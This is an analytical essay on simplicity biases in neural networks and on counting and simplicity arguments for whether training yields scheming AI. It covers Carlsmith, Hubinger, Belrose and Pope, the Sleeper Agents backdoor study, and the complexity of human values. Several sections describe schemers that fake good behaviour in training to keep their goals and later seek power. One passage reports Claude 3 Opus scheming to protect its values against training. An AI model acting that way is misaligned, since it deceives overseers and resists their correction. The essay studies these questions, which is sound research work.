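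It is less clear that λ describes the volumes that matter in practice. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volumes they measured shrank with an exponent of about N/2, as if the networks had no redundancy. They suspect this is because they measured changes in behaviour instead of loss, or because they weighted the space by the distribution of starting weights. Vaintrob has a different reason for doubting that the most redundant points determine the volume. *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform* describes a theory in which the volume depends mainly on a fixed number of degrees of freedom per neuron.

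### A bound for changing data

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derived an error bound that does not assume that all the data come from one source. It applies to a Bayesian learner that begins with a uniform distribution over all weight settings in some large box and updates on each correct label. Choose any setting w* and any tolerance ε. Let C(w*, ε) be log₂ of 1 over the share of the box in which the network gives nearly the same probabilities as w* for every possible input, with no surprisal differing by more than ε bits. Over N labels, the learner's total expected surprisal is then at most

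C(w*, ε) + Nε + the total expected surprisal under w*.

The proof resembles the dominance argument for Solomonoff induction. The learner's probability for the whole sequence of labels is an average over all settings in the box. A fraction 2^(−C) of these settings behave like w*, and each of them gives the sequence at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* gives it. If C is 10,000 bits when ε is 0.001, then over a million labels the learner does at most 11,000 bits worse than w*.

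The inputs can come from any source, and the source can change partway through, as long as the learner keeps receiving correct labels. Suppose it learns to classify animals from outdoor photographs and then is given indoor ones. All 11,000 bits of extra surprisal may fall on the indoor photographs, so the bound does not guarantee that a model will perform well in new conditions after training ends. Bushnaq also lists estimating C for real networks as an open problem.

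In this bound, C plays the part that program length plays in Solomonoff induction. Bushnaq's first conjecture about this correspondence is that a learner that averages over programs does as well as one that averages over network weights, apart from an added error that depends on how much description the architecture needs. He expects something like this to be true because programs can simulate networks. His second conjecture is that the network learner does nearly as well as any short program that runs fast enough, with an error that depends on the program's length, plus a constant. If both held, switching from programs to networks would matter little more than switching between programming languages.

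Bushnaq expects the second conjecture to fail for some architectures. His definition of a network includes polynomials with adjustable coefficients, and he doubts that random polynomials behave much like random programs. He had more hope for transformers that write out intermediate steps, because they can simulate a general computer with limited memory, but his attempt at a proof failed.

In the comments on *From SLT to AIT*, he explained the obstacle. In the dead-code argument, short programs get more weight because their unused bits can take any value. A strongly negative bias switches off an unused neuron, so its other weights hardly matter. But the bias has to stay negative, and the other weights have to stay small enough not to switch the neuron back on. Each unused neuron therefore uses up some bits, and the bound multiplies the program's length by a factor above 1. If the factor were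 1.5, a 1,000-bit program would count as 1,500 bits, and its weight would be 2^500 times smaller than in Solomonoff induction.

### Simple features, complex features and the amount of data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask which features of the data a network comes to rely on. They treat the learner as if it minimised the total length of a two-part code. The first part describes the model that uses a feature, and its length does not depend on the number of examples. The second part encodes the labels given that model, and each example adds the surprisal that remains because the feature does not predict the labels perfectly. As the dataset grows, the learner therefore shifts from features that need only a short model to features that predict the labels more accurately.

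They give the example of telling water birds from land birds in photographs. Water in the background is a shortcut that often works. The bird's shape is more complex but works everywhere. A still more complex method is to recognise the photograph's location and use what is typical there. The table shows the total number of bits each method needs, using illustrative numbers.

| Feature | Fixed cost | Cost per example | 1,000 examples | 50,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
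| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background | 100 | 0.20 | 300 | 10,100 | 200,100 |
| Shape of the bird | 1,100 | 0.10 | 1,200 | 6,100 | 101,100 |
| Signs of the place | 11,100 | 0.05 | 11,150 | 13,600 | 61,100 |

With these numbers, the learner switches from relying on background to shape at 10,000 examples, and then to signs of the place at 200,000. As the data increase, it first becomes more reliable in unfamiliar places, then less reliable.

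Marty and colleagues tested this on networks that had to classify pictures of handwritten digits as below or above 5. The colour of the digit was a shortcut, and its shape was the reliable feature. The pictures also had small watermarks that predicted the answer well, but a network could use them only by memorising many arbitrary patterns. As the amount of data grew, the networks switched from one feature to the next in the order the theory predicts.

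The theory starts from Kolmogorov complexity, but the measurements use a prequential code, in which a feature is complex if the network needs many examples to learn it. Marty and colleagues note that this measure depends on the learner. Their results support the claim that networks balance how hard a feature is to learn against how accurate it is, but a feature with a very short program could still be hard to learn.

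### Whether singular learning theory explains generalisation

In singular learning theory, a Bayesian learner with enough data concentrates on settings with a low λ. Some introductions to the theory present this as the reason neural networks find simple functions that do well on new data. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, objects that nothing in the theory connects a low λ with a simple function. He describes a 15-weight model that computes polynomials and argues that λ is lower for the more complicated polynomials. The first person to reply was unsure whether this held for his model but accepted that it holds for some models.

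One can build a smaller example with two weights, a and b. Let g be any complicated curve, and let the model compute

a × g(x) + (1 − a) × b × x.

When a is 1, the output is g(x) and b has no effect, so λ is 1/2. For the output to be zero everywhere, both a and b must be 0. A change in either one then changes the output, so λ is 1. The complicated curve g(x) therefore has a lower λ than the zero function, which is about as simple as a function can be.

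Daniel Murfet, one of the researchers behind the two-part code for networks, replied that singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than data can generalise at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data. Skalse agreed that this was his criticism. Another commenter defended the theory, arguing that its predictions are meaningful relative to a network's own loss and that K means little in terms of how a network learns. Skalse expects a low λ to go with simplicity in real neural networks, but thinks that this needs a separate argument.

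Skalse's own explanation combines the Oxford experiments with the claim that training resembles random sampling. He concedes that the experiments show a bias towards low complexity on many different measures but don't identify which one networks minimise. He guesses that fully connected networks favour functions with small Boolean circuits. That would differ from a bias towards low K, because a small circuit can also do only a little computation.

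### Gradient descent is not random sampling

The Oxford predictions, Bushnaq's bound and singular learning theory all treat training as sampling, in which the probability of finding a function depends on its volume and its fit to the data. In practice, training uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps. In 2021 Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis compared sampling with gradient descent on many datasets and architectures and found that they roughly agree on which functions are likely. Chiang and colleagues, whose work Scherlis and Belrose also cite, drew random weights until a network fitted the training data. On very simple tasks, these networks generalised much as trained ones do.

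Parity is a clear exception. Suppose each input is 100 bits, and the label is whether the number of ones in some hidden subset of those bits is odd. There are 2^100 possible subsets, so 100 bits and a short routine are enough to specify the function. Linear algebra can find the subset from somewhat more than 100 examples. But a guess that is wrong about even one bit of the subset agrees with the labels only half the time, so small changes to the guess give no sign of whether it is getting closer.

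In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion with Bushnaq and Kaarel Hänni, Vaintrob used parity to argue that networks do not learn the solution a Bayesian learner would favour. He thinks gradient descent reaches a solution only if a series of gradual improvements leads to it from a typical starting point. A network with other abilities, such as logical reasoning, might still solve parity by a longer route. Bushnaq agreed, and said his comparison of deep learning with Solomonoff induction was deliberately simplified.

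Scherlis and Belrose also think training probably does not sample exactly as a Bayesian learner would. They endorse a weaker hypothesis, that training ends in each low-loss region with a probability proportional to the region's volume, while sampling unevenly within it. They consider their results broadly consistent with this, but say more research is needed to confirm or refute any specific version.

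### From volume to program length

The measures differ in how directly anyone has tested them.

| Measure | What it depends on | Direct evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency under random weights | Architecture and distribution of starting weights | Counts for functions of seven inputs |
| Local volume | The same, and a tolerance | Estimates for networks with up to 31 million weights, with unknown error |
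| Local learning coefficient | Architecture and loss | Estimates for models with up to 6.9 billion weights |
| Bushnaq's C | Architecture, tolerance and the set of possible inputs | None yet |
| Cost of learning a feature | Architecture and training method | Digit pictures with added cues |
| Kolmogorov complexity | Reference machine | None, only stand-ins such as Lempel-Ziv |

One sound inference from these measures is that functions with a large volume have fairly short programs, though these may take extremely long to run. The inequality behind the Oxford bound implies that a function that random weights produce with probability P has a program of about log₂(1/P) bits, plus a description of the architecture and of how to draw the weights. The current estimates are too rough for this to be useful for a model like Pythia 31M, because the file of weights already gives a shorter program.

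The opposite inference, that a function with a short program has a large volume or is a likely result of training, has no such support. It would need something like Bushnaq's second conjecture, together with evidence that gradient descent finds functions in proportion to their volume, which it does not do for parity. The argument that training will probably produce a certain kind of AI because a short program could specify its goal relies on this inference.

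## Counting and simplicity arguments about scheming

A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training because doing so serves a further goal. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in each training task, or episode. One model collects coins because it values them, and another because it wants the reward. A schemer may want as many paperclips as possible in the long run, and collect coins so that training will not change this goal and its developers will later give it more power. All of these models get high reward, so the developers cannot tell from the scores which kind they have.

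Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, put the probability at about 25% that training would produce a schemer, a model that performs well largely to gain power later. The estimate assumes that the model is somewhat more capable than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and learned from long, varied real-world tasks. Two of the main arguments for expecting schemers ignore the path that training takes. One is that there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, and the other is that schemers can have simpler goals.

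### The strict and hazy counting arguments

The counting argument is about models that get high reward. A non-schemer in this group needs a fairly specific goal, such as getting gold coins or the reward itself. A schemer's goal can be almost anything, as long as it extends beyond the episode and good behaviour now helps achieve it later. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training will probably select a schemer.

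Carlsmith calls this the "strict" counting argument and does not rely on it, because it treats all the counted models as equally likely. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, counting restaurants favours Chinese food, but Bob may prefer Mexican. Someone who doesn't know his tastes might spread their probability over cuisines instead of restaurants, and then the count matters much less. Carlsmith adds that there may be infinitely many possible goals, in which case the argument needs a measure instead of a literal count.

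The count also leaves out how strongly training selects among goals. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals. One hundred steps could then overcome the imbalance, and a large training run may have more than a million.

This works only if something in training favours non-schemers. If both kinds of model gave exactly the same outputs with the same amount of computation, no number of training steps would favour one over the other. Carlsmith thinks training might favour non-schemers, because schemers put effort into reasoning about when to behave well. Even a small effect could be enough. Suppose this wasted effort makes a schemer give each correct output a probability 1% lower than a non-schemer does. Each example then favours the non-schemer by 0.0145 bits, and a Bayesian learner would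 need about 6,900 examples to make up 100 bits.

Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so without a good reason to think training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The argument still depends partly on how many goals could lead to scheming. He would not worry in the same way about a model that plays along because it wants its developers to get raises, since that requires one particular goal. He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal" but says it is the one that moves him.

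The strict argument starts with a count, which is combinatorial information, and adds a uniform distribution. The hazy argument is a judgement about the prior that the count supports but does not determine. The hazy argument is therefore harder to refute, but it gives no way to calculate a probability.

### A parody about addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, but a network that only memorises its training data can do anything on new data. There are therefore more networks that memorise than networks that generalise, so training should produce one that memorises. The premises are at least as good as those of the argument about schemers, but the conclusion is false.

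They worked this out for a network that other researchers had trained to add two four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions from problems to answers. This corresponds to about 1.43 billion bits of combinatorial information. Each correct answer in the training data leaves one in 19,999 of the functions, which removes 14.3 bits, so the 992 training problems remove only about 14,000 bits.

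If the remaining functions are equally likely, the network has a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any new problem right. Belrose and Pope say the share of these functions that solve more than half of the new problems is too small for standard software to compute. Working with logarithms gives a share of about 2^(−614,000,000). This is the "no free lunch" result for uniform priors, applied to sums. Real networks nevertheless learn to solve new problems.

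Belrose and Pope argue that networks can represent the memorising functions, so an inability to represent them does not explain the failure. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced such networks by the kind of poisoning that Scherlis and Belrose also used. The poisoned networks were almost perfect on their training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training of the same classifier reached 98.5% on new data. The poisoned networks were often close, in the space of weights, to networks that ordinary training finds. The parody also predicts that wider networks should do worse on new data because they can represent more functions, but they usually do better.

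The parody shows that a larger number of functions does not imply a higher probability, but not that schemers are improbable. In a reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith returned to the example of Bob. Suppose Bob's city has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and Bob went golfing. Counting leisure activities was misleading in this case, but that is little evidence about whether he went to a Chinese restaurant. To conclude anything about schemers, one would have to name a property that training favours and schemers lack. "Behaves the same way on new data" is not obviously such a property, since a schemer pursues the same goal throughout.

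Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments go wrong by relying on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all outcomes when there is no reason to favour any. The probabilities depend on how someone divides up the outcomes. If the outcomes are the six faces of a die, each has a probability of 1/6. If they are all the angles at which a die could come to rest, the principle implies that dice will often stand on their corners. If they are "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of 50%.

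Carlsmith accepts that the principle has these problems but asks what should replace it. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems reasonable to give each person a probability of roughly 1 in 1,000 of being the murderer, even though the murderer wasn't chosen by a fair lottery.

A more limited form of indifference, which Belrose and Pope attribute to the philosopher Michael Huemer, applies only to variables that explain others. If an AI had a separate "goal slot" whose contents explained its behaviour, this rule might allow counting goals but not behaviours, and the parody would no longer apply. Belrose and Pope doubt that AIs will have such slots. They point out that training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts, and they regard goals as a way of describing patterns in behaviour. One commenter replied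 that evolution also shaped whole organisms for their tasks, yet organisms turned out highly modular. Carlsmith's counterexample was a person who books a flight to New York because they want to go there. The person represents this goal explicitly, and it helps explain the booking.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger agreed in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that counting functions is invalid, but objected that one should instead count programs, written as infinite strings of bits. Short programs then account for more strings than long ones, by the dead-code argument.

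Another commenter gave a version in which all programs have the same length. Suppose a network amounts to a one-megabyte Python file (8 million bits), half of which is a table of the training data. The other 4 million bits can be anything, which gives 2^4,000,000 memorising files. A general rule that fits into one kilobyte leaves 7,992,000 bits free (for comments in the code, for example), so 2^3,992,000 times as many files contain the rule as contain the table. Counting programs therefore predicts that networks generalise, the opposite of what counting functions predicts.

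Hubinger then applied the same count to schemers. His simplified model consists of a world model, a search procedure and a goal. The aligned and the deceptive versions share everything but the goal, so he compares only the lengths of the goals:

- a is the length of the simplest aligned goal.
- l is the number of bits needed to make a goal long-term.
- b is the number of further bits needed to settle on a particular long-term goal.

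He assumes that l is less than a, and that a is less than l + b.

Let a = 20, l = 12 and b = 15. The simplest aligned goal takes 20 bits and the simplest deceptive goal takes 27, so the shortest program is aligned. It has 128 (2^7) times the weight of any single deceptive program. But there are 2^15 ways to fill in the last 15 bits of a deceptive goal. If they all work, the deceptive programs have a total weight of 2^15 × 2^(−27) = 2^(−12). The aligned program has a weight of 2^(−20), so the deceptive programs together have 256 (2^8) times its weight.

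This calculation assumes that most ways of filling in the last 15 bits produce a workable long-term goal. Some may not describe a goal, and others may describe one that an AI could achieve without power or that good behaviour in training would not advance. If 128 of the 32,768 continuations work, the two sides have equal weight, and if fewer work, the aligned program has more. Hubinger did not estimate what share work.

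The coding theorem also limits how large the advantage can be. To simplify, suppose all schemers that do well in training give the same outputs there as the aligned program. If the aligned program is the shortest program with those outputs, all the others together can have at most 2^c times its weight, where c is a constant that depends on the machine. An advantage of 8 bits is easily possible, but one of thousands of bits would normally imply that some other program with the same outputs is shorter than the aligned one.

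Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, objected that the argument allows only one non-deceptive goal. A model might pursue any of many quantities that track reward almost perfectly, which would make it neither exactly aligned nor a schemer. In the example, 256 non-deceptive goals of 20 bits each would cancel the schemers' advantage. Hubinger accepted the point and said he had chosen the simplest possible version to show that one can count consistently and still predict that networks generalise.

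He also thinks the simplest deceptive goal is probably shorter than the simplest aligned one, which would make a greater than l + b. If so, the conclusion no longer depends on the number of goals, and the argument becomes a simplicity argument.

### What the coin flips assume

Belrose replied that "indifference over infinite bitstrings" is a misnomer. No prior can give every infinite bitstring the same positive probability, because there are infinitely many of them. Belrose also said that the prior gives exponentially more weight to shorter programs, which is a substantial assumption and not indifference. Hubinger answered that the preference for short programs follows from a single assumption, that each new bit the machine reads is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

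Hubinger and Belrose are both partly right. Fair coin flips define a uniform distribution over infinite bitstrings. Each string has a probability of zero, but the strings that begin with any given 12 bits have a total probability of 2^(−12). The flips therefore favour no pattern of bits, as Hubinger says, but Belrose is right that the result favours some behaviours over others, because the machine determines what the bits mean.

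In the example, changing the machine can reverse the conclusion, even though the coin flips are still fair. Suppose marking a goal as long-term takes 10 more bits on a different machine, so that l is 22 instead of 12. The deceptive programs then have a total weight of at most 2^(−22), while the aligned program has a weight of 2^(−20), at least four times as much. The invariance theorem easily allows a difference of 10 bits between two machines.

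Hubinger recognised that the choice of machine is open, and proposed using one whose prior generalises about as well as real networks do. This rules out many machines, but it does not help us choose between the two in the example. They differ only in how many bits it takes to specify long-term goals, so they can make equally good predictions about sums and photographs.

Applying the principle of indifference to the bits is therefore harmless, but it doesn't settle anything about schemers. The conclusion depends on the values of a, l and b and on the share of workable continuations, and the machine determines all of these.

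### Counting weight settings

Belrose's larger objection was that neither count describes neural networks. Belrose saw no reason to expect conclusions about universal machines to hold for networks trained by gradient descent. Belrose might agree that training could lead to scheming if it followed Solomonoff's prior, since that prior may be malign, but took this as a reason to reject the prior as a model of deep learning.

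Hubinger replied that he had used bitstrings only to show what was wrong with the parody. He said he would be "very happy" to count settings of a network's weights, but that nobody understands the space of weights well enough. He had been similarly cautious in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the talk that popularised the argument. There he said that the biases affecting which model training produces are "actually really confusing", so he analysed two scenarios separately. In the first, the result depends heavily on the path training takes. In the second, training reaches much the same kind of model by any path. The counting and simplicity arguments belong to the second scenario.

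Another participant in the discussion with Belrose and Pope pointed out that a count over weights should use the distribution that the starting weights are drawn from. Such a count no longer relies on indifference, because engineers choose that distribution and anyone can look it up. It compares the probability of weights that fit the training data and produce a schemer with the probability of weights that fit the data and produce something else.

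| What one counts | Measure of information | Prediction for four-digit addition | What decides between schemers and others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functions | Combinatorial | Wrong answers to nearly all new problems | The number of behaviours, which is a bad guide to training |
| Infinite bitstrings | Algorithmic probability | Right answers, if adding has a short program | The machine and the share of workable goals |
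| Weight settings | Surprisal under the starting weights | Unknown, though random weights that fit the data do well on very simple tasks | Volumes that nobody has measured |

Measuring those volumes is far beyond current methods, which can only roughly estimate the size of the region around a single trained network. To compare schemers with other models, researchers would need examples of both and would have to add up the volumes of all the regions where each kind occurs. They would also have to show that gradient descent finds regions in proportion to their volume, which it does not do for parity.

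### Three senses of "simple"

The simplicity argument doesn't depend on schemers being numerous. Many goals can motivate scheming, so training can select a very simple one. A non-schemer needs a goal that closely fits the training reward, and such a goal may be complicated. If training favours simple models, it will therefore favour schemers. The meaning of this argument depends on which of Carlsmith's three senses of "simple" one uses.

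Hubinger uses "re-writing simplicity", the length of the program when rewritten in ordinary code. Carlsmith prefers "parameter simplicity", the number of weights the network uses, because it doesn't require translating the program into an arbitrary language and because weights are a resource that training has to divide up. Parameter simplicity is a kind of description length in the network's own code, although he leaves open how to measure it.

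Under "trivial simplicity", a hypothesis is simple if its prior probability is high. If half the people in a town are men and each person is equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" takes one bit of evidence to establish. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" takes more bits, so it is less simple.

Confusing these senses can make a counting argument look like independent evidence from simplicity. In the example with 12, 15 and 20 bits, someone who says that schemers' goals are simple may be thinking of the 12 bits it takes to specify that a goal is long-term. Those 12 bits describe the whole class and only restate the count. Any actual schemer has a particular goal, which takes at least 27 bits to specify.

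Carlsmith sees two ways training might favour simple models. A simpler goal could free some weights for other work that earns more reward. Training could also have a bias towards simplicity that does not depend on reward, as the experiments with random weights suggest. He finds the first explanation more compelling.

Belrose and Pope parodied this argument too, arguing that memorising should be simpler than generalising because a memorising network could compute something very simple, such as a constant, outside its training data. Carlsmith replied that it does not seem simple to fit the training data and then switch to a completely different function. The addition example supports him under re-writing simplicity. A program that adds correctly on the 992 training problems and prints zero for all others needs a list of those problems, which takes about 18,000 bits if they were chosen at random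 from the 100 million. A program that always adds needs no list. The parody fails because it considers only what the program does on new data and omits the information needed to tell new data from old.

### The cost of pointing at a goal

Carlsmith first uses a rough calculation to argue that schemers have at most a small advantage in simplicity, although people often assume a large one because human values are complicated. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million weights on average. Replacing honesty with the simplest possible goal would save at most about a millionth of the model's capacity.

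Even this is far too high, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty. It has to know what its developers want in order to pretend to want it. Every model in the comparison therefore has to represent honesty, reward and the rest somewhere in its world model. What matters is the complexity of the goal given the world model. If W is the world model and G is the goal, the total is

K(W, G) ≈ K(W) + K(G|W).

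K(W) is the same for both kinds of model, so it cancels out. K(G|W) may be small even when K(G) is large, because the goal can be specified by pointing to a concept the model already has.

Suppose the model has 2^50 concepts (about 10^15) that could serve as goals. Each concept can have its own 50-bit label, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits per label on average. If the simplest goal that doesn't lead to scheming has a label of average length, and each bit takes one weight, then choosing the simplest schemer-like goal instead saves at most about 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights.

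The saving exists only if some concepts are easier to point to than others. Carlsmith imagines a numbered database of concepts, where the developers' intended goal is number 12,634 and a goal that leads to scheming is somewhere in the first 100. Not counting the bits that mark where a number ends, pointing to the intended goal takes 14 bits and pointing to the other takes at most 7. But he warns against relying on this picture, because nobody knows whether networks store or retrieve concepts this way.

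Whether 50 bits are negligible depends on how simplicity influences training. If simplicity matters only because a model can use the freed weights to earn more reward, freeing 50 weights in a trillion will make almost no difference. If training instead produces models with probabilities proportional to 2^(−K), a saving of 50 bits makes a schemer about 10^15 times as likely as a non-schemer before the training data are taken into account. Carlsmith's estimate therefore addresses the argument from freed weights but not the argument from a universal prior. To dismiss 50 bits under such a prior, one would also need evidence that training favours non-schemers by more than 50 bits in some other way.

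One disadvantage Carlsmith mentions for schemers is that they have to reason about the value of reward and about when to stop cooperating, which may take extra weights as well as extra time. Hubinger leaves this out of his model by assuming that only the goal differs. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith said this extra reasoning seemed more important to him than any saving from a simpler goal.

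The simplicity argument also leads to a strange prediction. Suppose "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a model that understands physics. If training selects strongly for simple goals and the path it takes does not affect the result, a model that learned to collect gold coins should end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, even though hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith doubts that this would happen. One could avoid the prediction by assuming that concepts become easier to point to when they are important in training. But the intended goal and the reward are especially important in training, so this assumption would also favour non-schemers.

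Strong selection for simplicity can also remove a model's reason to scheme. A model has a reason to scheme only if behaving well in training protects its goal. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones, a schemer whose goal is not already the simplest will lose it however it behaves.

Belrose and Pope think the known biases of networks count against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. They gave scheming a probability of perhaps 0.1% in future systems unless someone builds it in deliberately. This figure is hard to compare with Carlsmith's 25%, because his covers only models that already pursue goals and learned from long tasks. The bias is evidence against scheming, but it concerns simple changes in inputs, and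 a large model may turn a subtle sign into a clear internal signal long before it selects an action.

### Later versions

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) separates considerations that the earlier debate often conflated. In this account, a motivation gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. Three kinds of motivation can do this about equally well: wanting reward or something close to it, scheming, and a combination of narrow motives that together earn full reward. Reinforcement alone does not decide between them, so the outcome depends on an "implicit prior", which covers everything else that influences training.

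Counting, simplicity and speed favour different kinds of model. Counting favours schemers over reward-seekers, because so many long-term goals lead to scheming. Simplicity favours both over a patchwork of narrow motives, because one general motive may take fewer weights than many narrow ones. Speed favours reward-seekers over schemers, because schemers first have to work out why reward is useful. It may also favour a patchwork over both. A schemer that does nothing in training except pursue reward may turn into a reward-seeker, as the unused parts of the network that hold its other plans weaken.

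The account gives no sizes for these effects, so we cannot tell from it which of them dominates. One commenter objected that counting arguments are invalid unless they rest on the actual prior of neural networks. Another doubted that speed belongs in the prior, since slowness should matter only if it lowers reward. The reply was that a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do in one pass, whatever the reward.

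*You Are What You Eat* (2025) extends the simplicity argument to training data that fully specify aligned behaviour, arguing that a bias towards simplicity could still lead to misalignment. Following human values may require many exceptions and fine distinctions. A simpler rule that ignores the rarest of them can have the shorter total description, because stating an exception takes bits and saves bits only when the exception comes up. With enough examples of the exceptions, the rule that includes them would have the shorter total description, just as the bird's shape eventually does compared with the background in the two-part account of features. This argument supports a worry about misalignment in general. An argument for scheming in particular would also have to show that the simpler rule is a long-term goal.

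*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also says that the outcome depends on the biases of training, which determine which goal a model adopts among those that fit the data. It rates the path to deceptive alignment, its term for scheming that deliberately disempowers humans, as "very unlikely to plausible", depending on those biases and on how developers use the model.

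In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments to the creationist claim that proteins are too improbable to have evolved. Both treat a search as a random draw. Evolution reuses parts that already work, and AI developers likewise start from human data and earlier models, so the number of possible minds is little evidence of which ones they will build. This is a good objection to the claim that AI will be hostile because most possible minds are. It has less force against Carlsmith's version, which grants that training finds a model with high reward and counts only such models. The objection works against that version only if the structure of the search also affects whether training finds a schemer or another high-reward model.

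A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* tried to avoid choosing a space by counting spaces instead. The commenter argued that there are many spaces over which one could spread one's uncertainty, and that minds that value human happiness take up a large share of almost none of them. Another participant called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and said it was open to the same objections. The argument needs a distribution over spaces but does not supply one.

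### What models have done

Experiments have shown that some scheming is possible. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, as scheming to protect its concern for animal welfare in some situations and its commitment to avoiding harm in others. It rarely schemed overall. Its training had made these values important, so they fit the hydrogen prediction badly. They also seem to vary with context, whereas Hubinger's model has a single goal slot.

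Current models also keep much of the behaviour they learned from human text, even after developers train them with rewards. Many probably finish training without ever trying some forms of cheating that would have earned more reward. This is a reason to doubt that reward alone determines their motives. The path of training therefore matters too, and the counting and simplicity arguments ignore it.

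Hubinger trusts experiments more than his theoretical argument. In the *Sleeper Agents* study, he and his colleagues trained models to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. Safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. He first said that this disproved the idea that training naturally removes deception, then agreed that "disprove" might be too strong. A critic in the discussion with Belrose and Pope replied that training may affect deception that researchers build in directly differently from deception that a model works out for itself in pursuit of a goal.

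The study is evidence about whether scheming would last once it began, while the counting argument is about how often it begins. To test that argument, researchers would have to train many models separately, without building in any deception, and count how many became schemers.

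## How much information human values contain

The debate about scheming compares the simplicity of goals that an AI might acquire in training. An older argument is about the goal people would want it to have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that human values are complex, meaning they have no short description. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia entry that he and others last revised in 2016, states this as a claim about Kolmogorov complexity, K. According to the entry, programmers who want an AI to do the right thing without learning anything more from people would have to give it a large amount of data about what is right.

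The entry starts with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. These do not seem to reduce to one another. A weak AI that cared only about happiness might give people more freedom, because freedom makes them a little happier. A powerful one could produce more happiness by creating huge numbers of maximally happy brains, and those brains would not need freedom. The entry concludes that a page of Python code could not express the list.

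### A length, a count and a probability

Call a goal acceptable if an AI that pursued it would achieve enough of what people value. The claim is then that K(G) is large for every acceptable goal G. People often confuse it with two other claims. One is a count: only a few of all possible goals are acceptable. The other is a probability: a random goal is unlikely to be acceptable. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* goes from length to probability in a single sentence, saying that because human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, "a random AGI is highly unlikely to maximize" them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.)

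Suppose that every possible goal is a string of 1,000 bits. The table shows three possible sets of acceptable goals, ignoring constants.

| Acceptable goals | Shortest description | Number | Chance that 1,000 coin tosses give one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the string of 1,000 zeros | Very short | 1 | 2^(−1000) |
| All strings with a K of at least 900 bits | At least 900 bits | Nearly all | Nearly 1 |
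| Only one string, with a K of about 1,000 bits | About 1,000 bits | 1 | 2^(−1000) |

If only the string of zeros is acceptable, acceptable goals are rare but can be described briefly. If all the complex strings are acceptable, every acceptable goal has a long description, but a string chosen by coin tosses is almost always acceptable.

The probability also depends on how the AI gets its goal. If a 20-bit program prints the zeros, the universal prior gives them a probability of about one in a million instead of 2^(−1000). If developers succeed 99% of the time in copying the single complex string into the AI, the AI will probably have an acceptable goal, even though it is rare and complex.

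Under the universal prior, N acceptable goals with complexities of at least k bits have a total probability of at most N × 2^(−k), up to a constant factor. An argument from high complexity to low probability therefore also has to assume that the acceptable goals are few compared with 2^k, and that the process that gives an AI its goal resembles the universal prior.

Yudkowsky's "fragility of value" is a version of the premise about numbers. Arbital gives the example of an exact specification of worthwhile happiness that takes 1,000 bytes. An AI with only 950 of them might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, for instance if the missing bytes contained the requirement that someone be conscious to enjoy the happiness. LessWrong Wiki compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly. There are 2^400 ways to fill in 50 missing bytes, and fragility means that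 hardly any of them are acceptable. Complexity does not imply fragility. If all strings with a K of at least 900 bits are acceptable, most of them remain acceptable after a change to any one bit.

The premise about the prior is in doubt for the same reasons as in arguments about schemers. If it were true, the complexity of human values would be almost irrelevant. A goal with a Kolmogorov complexity of only 100 bits has a probability of about one in 10^30 under the universal prior, so an AI with a goal drawn at random from that prior would almost certainly not have even that simple goal.

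One argument for a large K comes from Arbital, which argues that attempts to reduce all values to one principle will probably fail because most strings cannot be compressed. By the Kraft inequality, fewer than one 1,000-byte string in 10^24 has a program of 990 bytes or less. But this is a count of all strings, and human values were not chosen from them at random. A short program can produce the first million binary digits of pi, even though nearly all strings of that length are incompressible.

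The theorem about shortfalls gives a better reason. It implies that K is almost certainly large if many chance events in evolution and culture affected what people value. That seems likely, but nobody has estimated the number of bits.

Arbital also sets aside one kind of short program. A machine with perhaps 100 states might find human values by re-running evolutionary histories until it reached a species similar to ours. That would take an unrealistic amount of computation and might create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. If such a machine exists, the Kolmogorov complexity of human values is low, so the claim that it is high has to be limited to programs people could run.

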